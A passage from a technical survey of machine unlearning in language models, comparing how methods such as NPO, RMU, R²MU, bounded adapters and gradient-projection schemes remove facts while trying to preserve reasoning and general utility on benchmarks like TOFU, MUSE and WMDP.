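A model that has lost many facts might still be able to reason. Wang and colleagues define reasoning as tasks that need no prior knowledge of a subject, which includes working out how a compares with c if a > b and b > c. A model could do this even if it had lost every fact about the world.

Wang and colleagues hypothesized that facts and reasoning can be separated, though they did not claim that the two occupy different parts of the network. In their experiments, changing weights in the MLP layers, where earlier work had placed most facts, also changed scores on reasoning tests. An MLP layer behaves somewhat like a memory that returns certain outputs (values) for certain input patterns (keys). Wang and colleagues suggest that some of these key-value pairs may be used for facts, others for reasoning, and some for both. If enough pairs are used only for facts,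 a careful method could remove those and leave the rest alone. They did not examine which pairs do what, so their evidence consists of test scores.

### Tests that measure reasoning only loosely

Their main measure, the average over LAMBADA, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, fits their own definition poorly. LAMBADA comes closest, because the missing word depends on a supplied passage, but the model produces only that word. HellaSwag draws on everyday knowledge of how scenes unfold. ARC-Easy asks school science questions, and reasoning cannot replace a forgotten fact such as which materials conduct electricity. None of the three requires several written steps.

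A model can lose its ability to reason through several steps without scoring lower on multiple-choice tests. In *Slimming Down LLMs Without Losing Their Minds*, a 2025 study of ordinary fine-tuning without unlearning, a model's score fell from 33.5 to 3.7 percent on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, while its score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, went from 60.8 to 61.2 percent.

Wang and colleagues' GSM8K results cannot settle whether removing facts damages reasoning, because GPT-2 XL solved only about 27 of the 1,319 problems to begin with, and GPT-J-6B about 56. After they used their own method to remove the Wiki-Latest facts, the counts were about 28 and 50. If we treat the scores before and after as independent samples, GPT-J-6B would have had to lose about a third of its correct answers, and GPT-2 XL nearly half, for the drop to be distinguishable from chance. Wang and colleagues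 also ran GSM8K only on models whose weights they had edited directly, so the paper has no GSM8K result for the reversed loss. The collapse it reports for that loss was on the three looser tests.

### Removing knowledge from reasoning models

Newer models have more reasoning ability that unlearning can damage. Before its final answer, a reasoning model writes a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, and special markers show where the trace begins and ends. The trace complicates unlearning because it can reveal a fact that the final answer omits.

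Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, tested two models that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, one based on Llama with eight billion weights and the other based on Qwen with 14 billion. They removed the biology and cyberattack knowledge that WMDP tests, then gave the models three hard tests: AIME 2024, with 30 contest problems for strong American school pupils; MATH-500, with 500 competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, with graduate-level science questions that have four options each.

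NPO cut the Qwen model's score to zero on all three benchmarks. Random guessing would score about 25 percent on GPQA, so the model had probably stopped producing usable answers. RMU, which also keeps the model's internal states steady on text outside the forget set, did much less harm.

RMU had a different weakness. In the Llama model, about 20 percent of the traces on WMDP questions still contained relevant information. Wang, Fan and colleagues therefore built an extension, R²MU, which prompts the model to reason about pieces of the forget set and scrambles its internal states on the resulting traces too. The full method also includes a term that keeps the internal states steady on worked solutions to maths problems, and the table gives scores in percent with and without it. On WMDP, a lower score means more forgetting, and guessing gives 25.

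| Model and method | WMDP | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion: original | 62 | 33 | 86 | 39 | 53 |
| RMU | 31 | 26 | 86 | 36 | 46 |
| R²MU without the maths term | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| R²MU | 31 | 33 | 84 | 40 | 46 |
| Qwen, 14 billion: original | 76 | 53 | 94 | 50 | 73 |
| RMU | 31 | 33 | 73 | 41 | 68 |
| R²MU without the maths term | 31 | 7 | 26 | 18 | 68 |
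| R²MU | 31 | 50 | 91 | 48 | 68 |

The two versions of R²MU forgot almost the same amount, yet in the Llama model one solved 84 percent of MATH-500 and the other solved none of it. Lost knowledge cannot explain this difference, because contest maths does not depend on virology, and a model retrained without the hazardous material should still be able to do it. More likely, reasoning traces about viruses and algebra share a way of writing, such as restating the question, trying an option, and pausing with "wait" to check. Scrambling one kind of trace would then damage the other, much as unlearning TOFU's fictional authors damaged the phrasing that all its answers share.

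Both versions scored 46 percent on MMLU despite the difference between them. In the ReLearn study, too, MMLU and GSM8K scores barely changed while the model's answers to personal questions became unreadable.

The protection depends on tuning the strength of the maths term. With the term at a quarter of its final strength, the Llama model scored 40 percent on MATH-500 instead of 84. Two of the three reasoning tests resemble the maths solutions that the term protects, but scores on the third, GPQA, also recovered, so the benefit extended beyond maths.

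### Gradient ascent on reasoning models

Wang, Fan and colleagues did not report results for gradient ascent, but *GUARD* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the same Llama-based model in two settings. In the first, the model had to forget 5 percent of the authors in *R-TOFU* (2025), a version of TOFU that adds a written reasoning trace to every question. In the second, it had to unlearn 230 traces in which it had complied with harmful requests. The scores below are percentages. BBH is a collection of difficult puzzles, many of them about logic or language.

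| After unlearning | MATH-500 | BBH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55 | 52 | 37 |
| R-TOFU authors: gradient ascent | 42 | 46 | 36 |
| R-TOFU authors: with retain loss | 41 | 39 | 32 |
| Harmful requests: gradient ascent | 48 | 22 | 22 |
| Harmful requests: with retain loss | 52 | 23 | 23 |

The original model scored 86 on MATH-500 in the earlier study and 55 here, presumably because the test conditions differed, so scores are comparable only within a study. Forgetting authors hurt maths most, while unlearning harmful requests cut the BBH score by more than half and left GPQA near the level of guessing. A retain loss hardly helped. In the harmful-request setting, the retain set was SQuAD, a set of reading questions that may be too unlike logic puzzles to preserve performance on them.

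### Why long reasoning is fragile

A question on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU usually requires one correct choice, whereas a contest problem can take dozens of steps, and an uncorrected mistake in any of them may spoil the answer. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability r, all of them succeed with probability rⁿ.

| Reliability of each step | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
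|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |

If a model's reliability per step dropped from 99.9 to 99 percent, its success rate would fall by about one point on one-step problems and from 90 to 37 percent on 100-step problems.

The Qwen model's results after RMU are consistent with this. It lost 7 percent of its original score on MMLU, about 20 percent on GPQA and MATH-500, and 38 percent on AIME, whose problems typically need the longest solutions. If an AIME solution takes 100 steps, an extra failure rate of about 0.5 percent per step would produce that loss. But AIME is a coarse measure, since it has only 30 problems and the drop amounts to six of them, and harder problems may suffer for reasons other than length. The Llama model does not follow the pattern, since RMU left its MATH-500 score unchanged but lowered its MMLU score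 by seven points.

The formula can overestimate or underestimate failures in real reasoning. Reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back, so one bad step need not lead to a wrong answer. But failures are not independent, because an odd phrase early in a trace makes further odd phrases more likely, and repetition makes more repetition likely. The model also has to write the marker that ends the trace, or the problem goes unanswered even if the earlier steps were good.

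### Traces that collapse

Maccoby and Wang (2026) saw loops of this kind in *REDaCT* when they applied R²MU to R-TOFU. When they asked the Llama-based model what had inspired Kalkidan Abera, an invented author, to write about health, its reasoning trace repeated "to become" between line breaks and never reached the closing marker, so the model gave no answer. The unlearned models broke down like this on 95 percent of the questions in the 40-question forget set, 100 percent in the 200-question set and 99 percent in the 400-question set.

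This is consistent with the good maths scores that Wang, Fan and colleagues reported, because Maccoby and Wang counted collapses only on questions about the forgotten authors. R²MU deliberately scrambles the model's internal states on such material, but a retrained model would reason normally about Abera and conclude that it did not know the answer. Utility, a score based on questions about other invented authors, real authors and world facts, also dropped from 0.79 to between 0.55 and 0.59.

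Maccoby and Wang applied gradient ascent only to the reasoning traces, which *R-TOFU* had found to be the best compromise among the gradient-ascent variants it tried. Utility stayed at 0.76 or 0.77, largely because the model forgot little. On the smallest forget set, the model stopped revealing the fact in only 15 of 40 answers. Seven of those had collapsed, and the other eight contained invented details. On the largest forget set, collapse was rare, and about 95 percent of the answers that no longer revealed the fact were inventions.

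REDaCT leaves the weights alone and intervenes while the model is writing:

1. A small classifier reads the trace sentence by sentence and looks for information from the forget set.
2. When it finds some, the software cuts the trace just before that sentence and inserts a short sequence of learned vectors in its place.
3. The model continues from there, and the vectors steer it towards saying that it does not know. If the classifier flags another sentence, the process repeats.

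Maccoby and Wang learned the vectors in advance by rewarding refusals and penalizing the original continuation, which revealed the fact. They stopped the penalty once that continuation had become unlikely enough, whereas the reversed loss keeps pushing without limit. On all three forget sets, every response was a coherent refusal that did not reveal the forgotten fact. Utility stayed between 0.77 and 0.79. Responses to questions about the forgotten authors took 5.9 percent longer, and the classifier raised no false alarms on the retain set. Indirect questions that drew on several forgotten facts at once were slightly harder, and 7 percent of responses to them collapsed on the smallest set and none on the others.

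Maccoby and Wang describe the method as suppressing knowledge during use, since the model still contains every fact. Its success is therefore little evidence of whether a developer can remove facts from the weights without harming reasoning. They also did not run maths or logic tests, although those abilities should be intact because the weights are unchanged and the classifier does not respond to unrelated questions. Even the largest forget set is small, about one-sixty-seventh the size of the set that Wang and colleagues removed from GPT-2 XL.

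### Models that reason about images

Models that take pictures as well as text show similar damage. In *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) had two models with about seven billion weights forget some of a set of profiles of people, each with a photograph. Another model judged three times whether each piece of reasoning was valid and supported by the picture and text, and the majority verdict was used.

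In their tests on the Qwen-based model, every method that changed weights lowered the share of valid reasoning, both on the forgotten profiles and on those the model should have kept. R²MU did severe harm, and its traces often degenerated into repetitions of "wait". *LEMUR* (2026), a later study of the same kind of model, also found that gradient-based methods reduced the quality of reasoning on data outside the forget set. Both measures concern reasoning about a supplied profile, which is very different from contest maths but matches Wang and colleagues' definition, because the model is given the evidence.

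Li, Yao and colleagues' own method steers the model's internal states during use, as REDaCT does. To protect reasoning, they compare the internal states for step-by-step solutions with those for direct answers, and remove any part of the steering that points along the difference. With this protection, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about retained people stayed at 54 percent, and without it, accuracy fell to 34 percent. The drop suggests that the directions for recalling a person's details overlap with those for reasoning. But the unprotected version also lacked the check that decides which questions call for steering, so part of the harm probably came from steering the model where it wasn't needed.

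### Whether reasoning depends on stored facts

If reasoning is a separate skill, a careful method should be able to spare it, and some methods that change the weights come close. Two examples are R²MU with its maths term and Yan and colleagues' method, GUARD. GUARD rewrites the model's revealing traces so that they reach a natural "I don't know", and trains the model to write those instead. After GUARD removed 5 percent of R-TOFU's authors, the model's average score over MATH-500, BBH and GPQA was 47 percent, compared with 48 before. However, GUARD removed less from the trace than R²MU did, scoring 0.62 against 0.93, where 1 is complete removal.

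The opposing view is that some reasoning consists partly of stored knowledge. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence, which supports both views.

One method for removing memorized text uses curvature, which measures how sharply a model's loss bends as its weights move in a given direction. A memorized passage is very sensitive to certain weight changes, but these differ from one passage to another, so they mostly average out over a lot of text. Mechanisms that many texts share keep a high average curvature. Removing the directions with low average curvature should therefore erase memorized passages and leave general abilities intact.

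One editing method needs no list of facts to forget. For a weight matrix W, it computes the main directions v of the layer's inputs, each with a strength μ, and the main directions u of the gradients at its output, each with a strength λ. The component of W along a pair of these directions is uᵀWv, and its estimated curvature is λμ. The method ranks the pairs by λμ, keeps the top pairs that account for 60 percent of the total curvature, and sets the other components to zero. Researchers applied it to three MLP layers of OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion weights.

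The edited model could recite only 3.4 percent of a set of memorized passages, down from 99.9 percent, and its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19 to 23. Its remaining abilities, as a percentage of the original scores, were:

| Kind of task | Score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions about a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths | 66–74% |

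Logic and reading survived an edit that damaged factual recall, as Wang and colleagues' hypothesis would predict. Maths, which they also counted as reasoning, declined more than factual recall did. In one GSM8K problem, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model reached those numbers by exactly the same steps as before, but added them up to 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorized its sums, or that exact calculation may depend on narrow directions that few other tasks use.

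Under either explanation, arithmetic is vulnerable to an edit that indiscriminately removes rarely used directions. Removing a list of facts need not damage arithmetic, though, because the directions that store where someone lives may not be the ones used to add 80 to 160. Arithmetic is also not always the fragile part. In GUARD, gradient ascent on harmful requests preserved most of the MATH-500 score but ruined the BBH score, nearly the reverse of the curvature edit's effect.

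Scientific problems depend more clearly on stored knowledge than maths problems do. A GPQA question about a chemical reaction requires both chemistry and inference. A model that has forgotten hazardous biology may therefore score somewhat lower on GPQA, as a model retrained without that material probably would. The lost knowledge would not explain a lower score on AIME, a maths competition. Similarly, the facts that Wang and colleagues removed from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J-6B, such as where a governor lived or which language someone writes in, are of little use in arithmetic or logic. If a modern reasoning model became worse at maths after losing facts like these, the removal method would be the likely cause.

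## Changes to the loss that limit the damage

Plain gradient ascent does nothing to protect the rest of the model, and its updates against a fact don't weaken once the model has forgotten it. The weights can grow without limit, and the updates that remove facts often conflict with preserving what the model should keep. Researchers have proposed a separate fix for each of these problems, and some have abandoned ascent altogether.

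### Two ways to protect the rest of the model

The most common repair is the retain loss, which enters as a second term:

L = L_forget + λ L_retain

The number λ sets how much the retain set counts. In its usual form, L_retain is the ordinary next-word loss on the retain set. The alternative, the penalty on changed output probabilities, computes the KL divergence at each position, a measure of how far one list of probabilities is from another:

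Σ p(v) log(p(v) / p_ref(v))

Here p(v) is the current model's probability for token v, p_ref(v) is the original model's, and the sum is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. Suppose that in a retained sentence the original model assigns probabilities of 0.70 to the right word and 0.25 and 0.05 to two others. If unlearning swaps the last two probabilities, the ordinary retain loss stays at 0.36, but the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.32. The KL penalty preserves more of the model's behaviour using the same retained text, but training requires a copy of the original model or its stored predictions.

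Neither form is reliably better. In scores that Garg and colleagues collected for Phi-1.5, gradient ascent on 10 percent of TOFU's authors left a utility of 0.36 with the ordinary retain loss and 0.00 with the penalty. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* reports the reverse order on the BBC articles in MUSE, where the score on retained articles was 45 with the penalty and 27 with the ordinary retain loss. However, the model with the penalty still scored 50 on the removed articles, down from 64.

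Results for the same method also differ between papers. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) found that gradient ascent brought the score on retained BBC articles close to zero with either form. *GROM* (2026) reports a retained-knowledge score of 0.13 out of 100 on the Harry Potter part of MUSE after ascent with a retain loss. The retain texts in that part describe the same fictional world as the novels, so the two are hard to separate.

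A larger λ preserves more of the model's utility but eventually weakens the forgetting. Zhang and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 5 while using NPO to remove 10 percent of TOFU's authors. Model utility rose throughout, but forget quality rose only until λ reached 2, then fell. They suspect that a moderate retain loss preserves the phrasing of the answers, so that the model writes a normal sentence with the wrong name, as a retrained model would.

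*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) tested the effect of adding a retain loss on Qwen3.5-27B, using 236 examples to forget. Adding it to NPO raised the score for knowledge that should stay from 0.870 to 0.924, but lowered the score for forgetting from 0.893 to 0.716. Adding it to gradient ascent changed neither score by more than 0.01.

### The retain set as a sample of everything else

A retain loss is computed only on the text in the retain set. Choosing that set is easy in TOFU, because everything the model learned about the fictional authors, apart from the facts to be removed, is in a few thousand questions, and the utility test draws partly on those same questions. A pretrained model has learned from far more text than anyone can train on again, so a developer has to choose a sample. *CURaTE* (2026) points out that gathering enough good-quality text takes time, which delays every deletion.

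A small sample of retain text may be enough to preserve general ability. *RA²* (2026) compares 500 Wikipedia passages with smaller subsets, repeating passages so that the model trains on the same number each time. After unlearning, the MMLU score was 56.6 with all 500 passages, 52.9 with 250 and 56.0 with 25. The experiment covered only the paper's own method, so a plain retain loss may need more passages.

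Knowledge close to the forget set is harder to protect. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports an experiment that used NPO to remove facts about Steve Jobs's medical history. The MMLU score hardly moved, from 58.0 to 58.2, but accuracy on retained questions fell from 52 to 28 percent for the most closely related group and from 78 to 73 percent for the least related.

*On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (2024) argues that text similar to the material being removed is often scarce, because deletion requests tend to concern private details, rare behaviour and outdated expert knowledge. It found that the unlearning methods of the time worked poorly when retain data was limited.

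The problem grows with the forget set. Forty facts about one person have few closely related facts, and a developer could cover those by hand. The 26,896 Wikipedia facts that Wang and colleagues removed from GPT-2 XL concern thousands of people and places, and a retain set would need text close to each of them that doesn't restate any fact being removed. General text such as random web pages would protect grammar and common knowledge, but probably not the closely related facts.

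### Negative preference optimization

NPO makes the push fade once a fact is gone. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training a model on pairs of answers by making the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. They removed the preferred answer and treated every text in the forget set as rejected. The loss for one answer is

(2/β) log(1 + (p / p_ref)^β)

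where p is the probability that the current model gives the whole answer, p_ref is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a temperature setting. As p approaches zero, this loss approaches zero and, unlike the reversed loss, can go no lower. Differentiating with respect to log p shows that the gradient of NPO is the gradient of the reversed loss multiplied by

w = 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β)

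The weight w is 1 at the start, when p equals p_ref, and it shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes unlikely. The table shows how w affects the logit of a one-word answer when p_ref = 0.9 and β = 1.

| Probability of the answer | Push under gradient ascent | Weight w | Push under NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
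| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

At a probability of 0.001, NPO pushes about 1/450 as hard as gradient ascent, but this depends heavily on β. With β = 0.1, it still pushes 0.67 times as hard at that probability, and Zhang and colleagues proved that NPO turns into gradient ascent as β approaches zero.

The length of the answer also matters, because p is the product of the probabilities of all its words. If an answer has 20 words and the probability of each drops from 0.95 to 0.70, the probability of the whole answer falls by a factor of about 450. With β = 1, the weight is then about 0.004, so training barely lowers the answer's probability any further, although every word is still the model's first choice. SimNPO, the simplified form of NPO, divides the log-probability by the length of the text and drops the comparison with the original model.

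For the logistic-regression setting described earlier, Zhang and colleagues proved that under NPO the distance from the starting point after t steps lies between

C₁ √n log(C₂ηt/n + 1) and C₁ √n log(C₃ηt/n + 1)

where n is again the number of forget examples and η the step size. The logarithm comes from the fading weight. Let s be the amount by which log p has fallen for one example. Once s is large, w is about 2e^(−βs), so each step increases s by an amount proportional to e^(−βs). It follows that e^(βs) grows steadily with t, and s grows like log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million multiplies the distance by a thousand under gradient ascent and roughly doubles it under NPO. The distance still has no upper limit.

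### NPO on TOFU

The experiments on Llama-2-7B-chat agree with the theorem. When the task was to forget 1 percent of TOFU's authors, NPO reached a nearly perfect forget quality. At 5 percent, only methods based on NPO had a forget quality above 0.05. At 10 percent, only NPO with a retain loss exceeded 0.05 while preserving most of the model's utility. It was also the only method to exceed 0.05 at 20 and 30 percent.

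On the 50 percent task, NPO with the default retain loss reached a forget quality of only about 0.001. Zhang and colleagues then raised the weight of the retain loss to 5 for that task and to 12 for a 90 percent task. In both cases, forget quality exceeded 0.05 and utility exceeded 0.55. The 90 percent task required removing 3,600 answers about 180 authors, when other methods were failing with 400.

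TOFU makes this result easier to achieve in some ways. The model had learned the authors in five epochs of extra training, so forgetting 90 percent of them comes close to undoing that training. The retain set also contained every author the model was supposed to keep. For the tasks that involve forgetting up to 10 percent of the authors, the published comparison takes each method at the epoch with its best forget quality. This helps NPO less than it helps gradient ascent, because NPO's forget quality levels off and stays there.

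Others have had less success with NPO even on the smallest task. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a forget quality of 0.003 for NPO with a retain loss on 1 percent of the authors, using Llama-2-7B. Utility fell only from 0.62 to about 0.60, but the model had not forgotten those authors well enough to match one retrained without them.

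### Where NPO still collapses

Tests on knowledge from pretraining are less favourable. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, used NPO to remove hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. Its MMLU score fell from 59.8 to 30.8, not far above guessing. They also used it to make Llama-3-8B forget 50 famous people from RWKU. The score on those people dropped from 83 to 6, but the score on neighbouring facts, which the model should have kept, also dropped, from 85 to 8. Adding a retain loss, trained on the Wikipedia pages of 50 other people, raised the score on neighbouring facts only to 13.

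NPO also scored zero on retained BBC articles and removed all measured reasoning from a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. A bounded loss limits how far training pushes a fact that the model has already lost, but it does not limit the damage caused by removing that fact. Because the weight w starts at 1, NPO's first steps are as strong as those of gradient ascent. Each new text in a large forget set also starts with a weight close to 1, and the parts of the updates that different texts share add up. This is probably why NPO does well on 40 questions that it revisits many times but badly on a long stream of new texts.

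### Bounded adapters

Garg and colleagues kept the reversed loss but limited the growth of the weights. In the MLP layers, they replaced the matrix that LoRA adds to the original weights, a product ABᵀ, with sin(ωABᵀ), where ω sets how quickly the sine oscillates. The sine applies to each entry separately, so no weight can move by more than 1. This method works only for added matrices, because applying a sine to the original weights would overwrite what the model learned in pretraining.

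On Phi-1.5, Garg and colleagues combined the sine with gradient ascent and a retain loss to remove 10 percent of TOFU's fictitious authors. Forget quality was 0.94, and utility stayed at 0.52, its level before unlearning. Ordinary LoRA with the same loss had a forget quality of about 10⁻¹⁵ and a utility of 0.28. They describe their result as an improvement of about three orders of magnitude over the strongest alternative. However, the gap is much smaller for another method in the same table, ME+GD, which had a forget quality of 0.79 and a utility of 0.52.

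The bound may not be the main reason sine works. A limit of 1 per weight prevents infinite growth but still allows changes large enough to ruin the model. Tanh has the same limit but reached a forget quality of only 0.34. Sine also gives the added matrix a higher rank, which means the matrix can change the layer in more independent directions. This may help separate what the model should lose from what it should keep.

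On the BBC articles, the sine version scored 42 on retained articles, down from 55. It scored 5 on the removed articles, compared with 33 for the retrained model, so it forgot more than retraining would have. It also did well with passages from the pretraining text of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, where average accuracy on the reasoning tests rose from 49.8 to 52.1 percent. Ordinary LoRA with the same loss lowered it to 45.0 percent.

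### Smoothed gradient ascent

Pang and colleagues change the direction of the updates by giving the model something to learn for each text that it has to forget. They pair the text with K − 1 "normal" texts on similar subjects, which come from the retain set or from GPT-4o-mini. A number r, the smoothing rate, then sets the weights:

- Text to forget: −(1 − r(K − 1)/K)
- Each normal text: −r/K

A negative weight means gradient ascent and a positive weight means ordinary training. With K = 4 and r = −2, the text to forget has a weight of −2.5 and each of the three normal texts has a weight of +0.5. With r = 0, only gradient ascent remains.

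The weights always add up to −1, so ascent outweighs ordinary training for every negative r. In the example, the method amounts to gradient ascent with a retain loss of relative weight 0.6. It also uses retain text chosen to match each item in the forget set, but the ascent remains unbounded.

The results are mixed. When the task was to forget 1 percent of TOFU's authors, the best smoothing rate raised the forget quality of OPT-2.7B, an older model from Meta, from 0.05 to 0.40. On Llama-2-7B, forget quality was 0.007, the same as with gradient ascent, but it reached 0.27 when GPT-4o-mini wrote the normal texts. The best rate differed between models, and Pang and colleagues identified it from the test scores, which depend on a retrained model.

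Pang and colleagues also removed 400 passages of the first Harry Potter book. On Llama-2-7B, perplexity on ordinary text was 9 before unlearning, 47 after gradient ascent and as low as 11 after smoothing. On OPT-2.7B, gradient ascent raised it from 16 to about 10⁷¹. The lowest value they list for smoothing on that model is about 670,000, which is still worse than random guessing. On the BBC articles, smoothing raised the retained score from 0 to 1.95 out of a possible 55. They count this as a success because their criterion requires only a nonzero score.

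### When the two gradients conflict

Adding a retain loss to a forget loss makes the model follow the sum of two gradients, which may point in opposite directions. Xiao and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of −0.40 between the two gradients over 100 training steps on text about cyberattacks, where −1 means exactly opposite.

Their remedy changes how the gradients combine. They first adapted PCGrad, a technique from training models on several tasks at once. Let g_f be the gradient of the forget loss and g_r that of the retain loss. Whenever the two conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, PCGrad removes from g_f the part that runs against g_r:

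g_f − (g_f · g_r / |g_r|²) g_r

SAGO compares the forget gradient g_f and the retain gradient g_r weight by weight. It uses the forget gradient where their signs agree and the retain gradient where they differ. In a model with two weights, if g_f = (−5, 2) and g_r = (1, 1), the combined gradient is (1, 2). Training steps against the combined gradient, so a small step lowers the retain loss if the dot product of that gradient with g_r is positive and raises it if the dot product is negative. Here the dot product is 3, so the retain loss falls.

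| Way of combining | Combined gradient | Dot product with g_r |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−4, 3) | −1 |
| PCGrad | (−2.5, 4.5) | 2 |
| SAGO | (1, 2) | 3 |

With PCGrad, the first weight still moves against the retain gradient g_r, but the change in the second weight compensates. SAGO never moves any weight against g_r.

The next table gives results for three forget losses, each combined with a retain loss. The first three score columns show MMLU after removing hazardous biology (59.8 before). The last three show scores on facts neighbouring the 50 people removed from the model (85.1 before).

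| Forget loss | MMLU: sum | MMLU: PCGrad | MMLU: SAGO | Neighbours: sum | Neighbours: PCGrad | Neighbours: SAGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.1 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 15.5 | 18.8 | 32.1 |
| NPO | 38.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 | 13.1 | 28.4 | 41.7 |
| SimNPO | 26.7 | 56.4 | 57.4 | 44.9 | 53.5 | 56.9 |

Forgetting was about as strong with all three ways of combining the gradients. The facts, the model and the two losses were the same each time, so much of the MMLU damage evidently came from how training combined the gradients. Neighbouring facts fared much worse, and even the best combination lost a third of them, presumably because the method can protect only knowledge that the retain set's gradient reflects. The method must also compute and store two gradients at every step.

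A related projection protects earlier deletions instead of retained text. Belieni and colleagues applied theirs to five successive requests of 40 TOFU questions each, using a Llama-3.2 model with three billion weights. Utility started at 0.67. After the fifth request, it was 0.22 with gradient ascent alone and 0.57 with the projection added. For NPO, the figures were 0.46 and 0.57. The projection also made the gradient-ascent model give more of the removed answers, with an overlap of 0.38 compared with 0.07 without it, though the model without the projection had collapsed.

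In tests of removing facts about 20 real people, the projection kept SimNPO's utility at 0.72 instead of 0.62 but made no difference to NPO's final utility. Each request also leaves fewer directions for later updates to use. It may reserve up to 256 per layer, so eight requests of that size could fill a layer with 2,048 inputs. Belieni and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the number of requests.

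### Forgetting without ascent

The method in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* starts by training the model to know the forget set even better. This is ordinary training, which converges, and a penalty on changed probabilities keeps the model steady on the retain set. The researchers then move the weights the opposite way from the original model:

θ_new = θ_ref + α(θ_ref − θ_mem)

Here θ_ref stands for the original weights, θ_mem for the weights after the extra memorizing, and α for the strength. If memorizing moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, then α = 4 sets it to 0.42. The direction is close to NPO's, but a developer can choose the distance afterwards. Computing five versions of Llama-2-7B with different strengths took 4.7 seconds.

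On TOFU, the best version had a forget quality of 0.068, just above the threshold, and lost no utility. On the BBC articles, its score on retained material fell only from 55.2 to 54.8, while its score on the removed articles fell from 64 to 1. The method may work less well on facts the model already predicts almost perfectly. Further training on such a fact produces hardly any gradient, so the memorizing step barely moves the weights that hold it, and raising α to compensate would also magnify every other change.

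Models can collapse even without ascent. Belieni and colleagues also trained models with the ordinary loss to answer "I don't know" to the questions in the forget set, together with a retain loss. The utility of their one-billion-weight model fell from 0.56 after the first of the five requests to 0.04 after the fifth. With the projection, utility after the fifth request was 0.47. A likely cause of the collapse is that models trained this way also refuse common-knowledge questions, as Zhang and colleagues found in their own tests.

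Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, avoid a fixed refusal by training the model on its own answers:

1. The model writes several answers to a question in the forget set.
2. A scoring rule favours answers that differ from the original model's answer, and the procedure picks one at random, with higher scores more likely.
3. The model trains on the chosen answer with the ordinary loss, alongside a retain loss.
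4. The process repeats with the updated model.

Suppose the model reveals the fact in 90 percent of its answers, writes two answers each time, and always trains on the better one. If it learned to match the selected answers exactly in each round, the share of answers without the fact would rise from 10 percent to 19, 34, 57, 81 and then 97 percent over five rounds. Scholten and colleagues prove that the average score converges to the maximum, provided that the model starts with some chance of giving a top-scoring answer and that sampling and training introduce no errors.

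Like the vague answers in ReLearn, these answers determine where the probability goes, and they are sentences that the model would have written anyway. The forget loss doesn't need the correct answer, which matters when that answer is someone's private address. On TOFU, with models of up to 12 billion weights, the method reached better combinations of forgetting and utility than gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and training on refusals. However, the model has to generate answers repeatedly, which would take considerable computation for tens of thousands of facts. The method would also start slowly on well-known facts, because a model that gives the correct answer 999 times in 1,000 rarely produces an alternative to train on.

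### The repairs on a common test

The scores below for several of these methods on the BBC articles with Llama-2-7B come from Pang and colleagues, Garg and colleagues and *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*. They measure how well the model answers questions about the articles. A range means that two papers report different scores.

| Method | Removed articles | Retained articles |
|---|---|---|
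| Original model | 64 | 55 |
| Retrained model | 33 | 55 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 28–31 | 7–27 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 |
| NPO with retain loss | 55 | 41 |
| Smoothed gradient ascent | 0 | 2 |
| Bounded adapters (sine) | 5 | 42 |
| Memorizing, then reversing | 1 | 55 |

No method matches the retrained model in both columns. Gradient ascent with a retain loss comes close on the removed articles but loses much of the rest. The last method keeps the rest but forgets too much of the removed articles. The comparison also favours newer methods, because researchers tune their own method and often copy the scores of other methods from earlier papers.

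There is little evidence on facts learned in pretraining rather than added training. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) tests NPO on zsRE and a version of CounterFactual, two of the collections that Wang and colleagues used. The model was still fluent afterwards, with a perplexity of about 13, but it kept about 31 percent of the targeted facts on zsRE and 17 percent on CounterFactual.

In the largest such test of the gradient-conflict methods, Xiao and colleagues removed knowledge of 50 people, while Belieni and colleagues removed knowledge of 20. Researchers have tested smoothed ascent, the memorizing method and training on the model's own answers only on material that the models learned in added training. None of these studies removed nearly as many facts as the 26,896 whose removal with the reversed loss ruined GPT-2 XL.

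## Editing weights directly instead of reversing the loss

Most of the repairs described so far use gradient steps to find new weights. Researchers who edit models calculate the change instead. They treat part of the network as a memory of facts, decide what that memory should return, and solve an equation for the weights that would return it. Wang and colleagues built their weight-editing method on this approach.

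### An MLP layer as a memory

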